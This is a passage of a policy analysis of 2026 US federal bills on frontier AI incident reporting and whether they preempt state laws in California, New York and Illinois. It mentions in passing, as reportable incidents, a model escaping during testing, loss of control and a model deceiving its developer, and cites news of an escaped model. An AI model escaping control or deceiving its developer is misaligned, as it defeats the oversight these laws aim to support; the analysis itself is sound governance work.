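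According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), the draft would have preserved state laws on what happens after a developer deploys a model, along with product liability and general laws on matters such as civil rights and privacy. This division was poorly suited to incident reporting, because a model can escape during testing, or a thief can copy it, months before any customer uses it. A state could have regulated the finished chatbot but could not have required a report on either event.

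In return, large developers would have reported critical safety incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models. The draft gave CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's definition of an incident didn't require actual harm, so it was broader than the state definitions in that respect. But the definition didn't include a model deceiving its developer, the one warning sign that the state laws do cover.

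Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because it displaced so much state law. Some conservatives disliked the preemption too. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

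### The July bill and section 9(b)

Seven weeks later the same six members introduced the part about frontier developers as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect the child safety and consumer laws that opponents of the 2025 moratorium had rallied to protect. Its sponsors were targeting the reporting laws, and the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples.

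The June draft's wording clearly covered all three state laws, but the word "new" makes it less certain that the bill would. All three have already been enacted, so California could argue that SB 53 imposes nothing new. A developer would cite the sponsors' summary in response, though judges usually give more weight to a statute's text.

Under the July bill, developers would report incidents to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The commerce secretary would appoint this official without a Senate vote. But any state attorney general could opt in to receive the reports, and could then sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

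This would in some ways be a better check on the national executive than the present state laws. A Republican attorney general in a state with no reporting law could ask for copies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines an incident to include any theft of a model's weights and any loss of control, even if nobody suffers harm. It also restores the deception category. OpenAI would have had difficulty arguing that the Hugging Face breach fell outside this definition. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed to that week's news of an escaped model when she helped introduce the bill. She said in the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

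The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organization. It could see unredacted records at any time and would have 72 hours to refer any imminent catastrophic risk it found to the commerce secretary. The bill also provides for sending referrals to attorneys general who opt in, which would give states a source of information besides the developer's own account. Of the three state laws, only Illinois's has anything similar, a yearly audit.

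However, much of this would depend on one federal official. The Under Secretary could write the rules for how states opt in and receive reports, and would license the verifiers and be able to revoke their licenses. The Under Secretary could also raise, but not lower, the computing and spending thresholds that determine which companies must comply. A complicit executive could use these powers to delay the states' copies or exempt a favored developer. It would have trouble doing so quietly, because new rules require public notice and comment, and a higher threshold couldn't take effect for 180 days.

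The bill also keeps the state laws' thresholds for catastrophic risk and their exclusion for lawful federal activity, so a developer could probably still build the politically loyal model from the earlier hypothetical without reporting it. Section 9(b) would prevent a state from closing that gap with a new duty.

### The turn to floor preemption

On November 19, about two weeks after Democrats won the House, Trahan released a new outline of the FRONTIER Act that turns section 9(b) into floor preemption, so state laws more protective than the bill would survive. Ten days later she still hadn't released the full text. ARI and other advocacy groups had pressed for a floor in September, urging senators not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards. Trahan may have lost Republican support over the change. As of December 4 she was still talking to Obernolte, but he had not formally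 joined the revised bill, Hashim and colleagues report.

Two proposals from the first week of December would also leave stronger state laws in place, and both would give federal officials more information than a developer's report. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require federal approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and private verifiers would do the testing.

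The draft SAFE AI Act comes from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. These evaluators might notice an escape that the company preferred not to report, but a complicit administration could tell them to keep quiet. Most of the draft's measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months, so the state laws would have to cover that period.

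### Where one incident report would go

Suppose a thief copies the weights of an unreleased model, and nobody has been harmed yet. The table shows what would happen to the report of that theft under each design.

| Design | Who receives the report | Does a state get it? | Who can act if the federal recipient doesn't? | Does the federal regulator answer to the president? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present state laws, no federal statute | Nobody, because the theft isn't reportable until someone dies or is injured | No | A state using its older laws, if it hears of the theft | There is no federal regulator |
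| June draft | CAISI | No state could require it for three years | Congress, or a state using its general laws | Yes, through the commerce secretary |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Under Secretary of Commerce | Yes, if its attorney general has opted in | Attorneys general who have opted in, if the developer broke the law | Yes, through the commerce secretary |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act | Probably a new Commerce Department regulator | Only if a state law or the final federal text requires it | States, under any law that survives | Yes, through the commerce secretary |

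Floor preemption would let states require this report, but California, New York and Illinois would first have to broaden their definitions of an incident. If the revised FRONTIER Act dropped the July bill's opt-in for attorneys general, those states would not learn of the theft under their current laws.

Under every federal design, the regulator works for a commerce secretary whom the president can fire. Congress could try to make the regulator independent, but the Supreme Court has limited Congress's power to do so. *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) held that Congress couldn't stop the president from firing the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will. Sending the states a copy of developers' reports is a more dependable safeguard than trying to make the regulator independent.

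### The case for one national standard

The best reason to put the federal government in charge is that a report is of little use to an official who can't interpret it. An intelligence agency could compare a report of stolen model weights with what it knows about foreign hackers, and might recognize the theft as part of a campaign against several companies. A state official without a security clearance couldn't lawfully see that intelligence.

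The federal government can also act nationwide, which no state can do. Under the July bill, the commerce secretary could suspend a model across the country if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding. A developer that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million a day for each violation.

A single set of reporting duties would help most in the first hours of an emergency, when the engineers trying to contain a breach may be the only people who can explain it. If states use different definitions and deadlines, the company's lawyers have to take up those engineers' time to work out which rules apply. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, defended the July bill as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork". A federal duty would also apply to developers that have no connection to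 California, New York or Illinois.

The technology trade group CCIA adds an economic argument, estimating in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that this figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for judging the cost of sending an incident report to a second office.

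Federal expertise would need money and staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a federal check on models before release would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to carry it out. If the July bill's bar on state duties took effect at once, developers could go months without a state or federal duty to publish a safety framework. The bill gave the Under Secretary 180 days to write the main rules and existing large developers a year to publish their frameworks.

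Most of these advantages don't require the federal government to be the only recipient. A developer could fill in one federal form, with one definition and one deadline, and send it to both the federal agency and the state. The federal agency would still have its experts and its classified intelligence.

### State enforcement and "reverse federalism"

Congress has often written a national rule and let states help enforce it. State attorneys general can sue under the 1998 federal law on children's online privacy and, since 2009, under the federal rules on health records. A state that enforces a federal statute avoids some of the objections a developer could raise against a state law, such as that it burdens interstate commerce. The president couldn't revoke the state's enforcement power by executive order.

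The details of such a law can still favor the federal agency. Under the children's privacy law, a state generally has to notify the Federal Trade Commission before it sues, and it can't sue a company while the commission's own case over the same violation is pending. This rule normally prevents duplicate lawsuits, but a complicit agency could protect a developer by filing a weak case and letting it drag on. An AI reporting statute could avoid this by letting states proceed anyway, or by letting a judge decide whether the federal case is serious.

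OpenAI has proposed what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states would pass closely matching laws that become a national standard in practice and give Congress a model to adopt. OpenAI's support for the Illinois law fits this plan. So does the text of the FRONTIER Act, which takes its four kinds of incident and most of its definition of catastrophic risk from the state laws.

This approach lets several recipients keep getting reports while Congress debates, and it lets Congress see how the rules work before adopting them. But it also carries any flaw in the shared wording into every law that uses it, as the Hugging Face breach showed. Matching the text also doesn't settle whether states would keep receiving reports after Congress passed its own version, and a company that mainly wants uniform rules has little reason to insist that states keep receiving them.

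A developer's support for national rules doesn't guarantee strong ones. In October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and warns that it could forestall stronger regulation later.

### Who decides that a state law is "more protective"

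Floor preemption requires someone to compare the state and federal laws, and each may be stricter in different ways. California's SB 53 defines an incident more narrowly than the July FRONTIER Act and has a lower maximum penalty, because the federal fine would grow every day. But SB 53 also sends reports to a second government. A judge who compared the laws as a whole might find SB 53 less protective and strike it down, while one who compared them provision by provision would have to decide whether a second report adds any protection.

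Earlier privacy laws offer two models. Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which covers financial privacy, a state law remains in effect if a federal agency determines that it gives people greater protection. Federal health privacy rules preserve state laws that are "more stringent" and define that term in some detail, which gives courts a standard to apply.

Letting the federal regulator decide would be a poor choice for AI reporting, because a complicit executive could find that every state reporting law was less protective. Congress could require substantial evidence for such a finding, as the Dodd-Frank Act does for the bank regulator, but a state would still have to challenge the finding in court. Judges are more independent than the regulator, but a developer might withhold its reports while the case continued.

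Congress could prevent much of this by defining "more protective" itself. It could count any state law as more protective if the law requires a developer to report sooner, report more kinds of events or send the report to another government. It could also preserve SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 by name. Otherwise, a company might argue that a strict state rule makes people less safe because a short deadline distracts engineers or a detailed report could help a hacker.

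Even if Congress left the state laws standing, California and Illinois could still lose incident reports through their own federal equivalence clauses.

### Designs that keep a second channel

The simplest safeguard is to make the developer send its report to the states and the federal agency at the same time. The July bill nearly did this, but it let the Under Secretary write the procedures for the states' copies. Congress could instead write the procedures into the statute and have developers send the copies directly to the states. To limit leaks, every participating attorney general could get a short notice, and only a few states with secure systems could get the technical details.

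Members of Congress could also receive the incident reports. The July bill would send Congress each order suspending a model and a twice-yearly report on the use of that power. That wouldn't expose a commerce secretary who protected a developer by not suspending its model, because there would be no order to send. It would be more useful to send copies of the incident reports to the senior member of each party on the relevant committees, because the president's party couldn't then keep them from the other party.

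Congress could also set an expiry date. In the June draft, both the freeze on state laws and the new federal duties would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A state could then have enforced its law again without passing a new one. But three years is most of a presidential term, and a state office with no reports to read could lose its staff in that time. Congress might also keep extending the freeze, as it did with its ban on taxing internet access.

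Congress could instead make preemption conditional on the federal agency publishing how many reports it receives and what it does about them. If the agency stopped, state duties would return automatically. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, could judge whether the agency met the condition. The July bill gave the office a similar task, a yearly report on whether the verification organizations were independent of the AI industry.

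### The effect of a Democratic House

No frontier AI bill was close to passing in early December. The House sent H.R. 9925 to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after that. In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had been negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws. According to Stan, it would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let companies challenge a blocked release in federal court. In October, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that a Senate deal looked a long way off and that some Democrats feared Republicans would force through their own bill between the election and January.

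From January 2027, Republicans will need Democratic votes to pass preemption in the House. They might get some, because three Democrats, including Trahan, sponsored the July version of section 9(b). Democrats will also control the House committees, which can subpoena the Commerce Department and AI companies without a new law.

A bill that set only a minimum would normally need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who has opposed most state regulation of AI. If he vetoed it, an override would need two-thirds of both chambers. If neither side can pass its version, the state laws will stay in force with their current gaps.
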